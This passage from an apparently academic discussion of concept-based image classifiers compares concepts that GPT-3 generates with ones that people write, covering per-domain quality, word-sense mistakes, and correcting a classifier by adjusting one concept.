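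LaBo's large lead over experts on birds may come partly from the number of phrases, since it used 50 for each of 200 species. With that many scores, a classifier can recover much of the original image information regardless of what the phrases mean. None of these experiments gave annotators Flock's task of comparing examples and also gave a language model the same task with the same number of concepts. So there is no good evidence yet on whether a language model's concepts work better than ones people write for the purpose.

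The quality of GPT-3's concepts also varied by subject. Workers picked 38% of the class photographs as fitting its phrases for human actions, 33% for food and 28% for birds, but only 15% for skin lesions, 12% for aircraft and 11% for flowers. For aircraft, it tended to supply details that may be true but can't be seen in a photograph, such as "first flown in 1985". With one image per class, LaBo did worse than the plain linear classifier only on the flower dataset.

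GPT-3 also sometimes described the wrong sense of a name, because the prompt didn't specify which sense the dataset used. It described birds when asked about the flower called "bird of paradise", and a clergyman when asked about a dahlia called "Bishop of Llandaff". Yang and colleagues reduced such mistakes by adding the word "flower" to the prompt. A person looking at the photographs catches these errors immediately, and a language model that takes images as input should too.

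Looking at the data helps less when an organisation has to choose what a concept means. A moderation team may or may not count a post as racist if it quotes a slur to complain about it. A language model will label the post either way, perhaps consistently, but it can't decide what the team's rule should be. Similarly, someone at a company has to decide which complaints count as "urgent". A few labelled examples of the difficult cases would convey that decision to the language model better than the word alone.

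It is also hard to hand over the job of correcting a classifier in use to a language model, since the model may fail on the concept that needs correcting, as it did in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiments. De Santis and colleagues describe a skin lesion that their classifier mistook for a common skin cancer because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that one concept to zero produced the right diagnosis. They knew to do this because the dataset recorded the answer. In a clinic, someone would have to look at the lesion and recognise that the nests weren't there.
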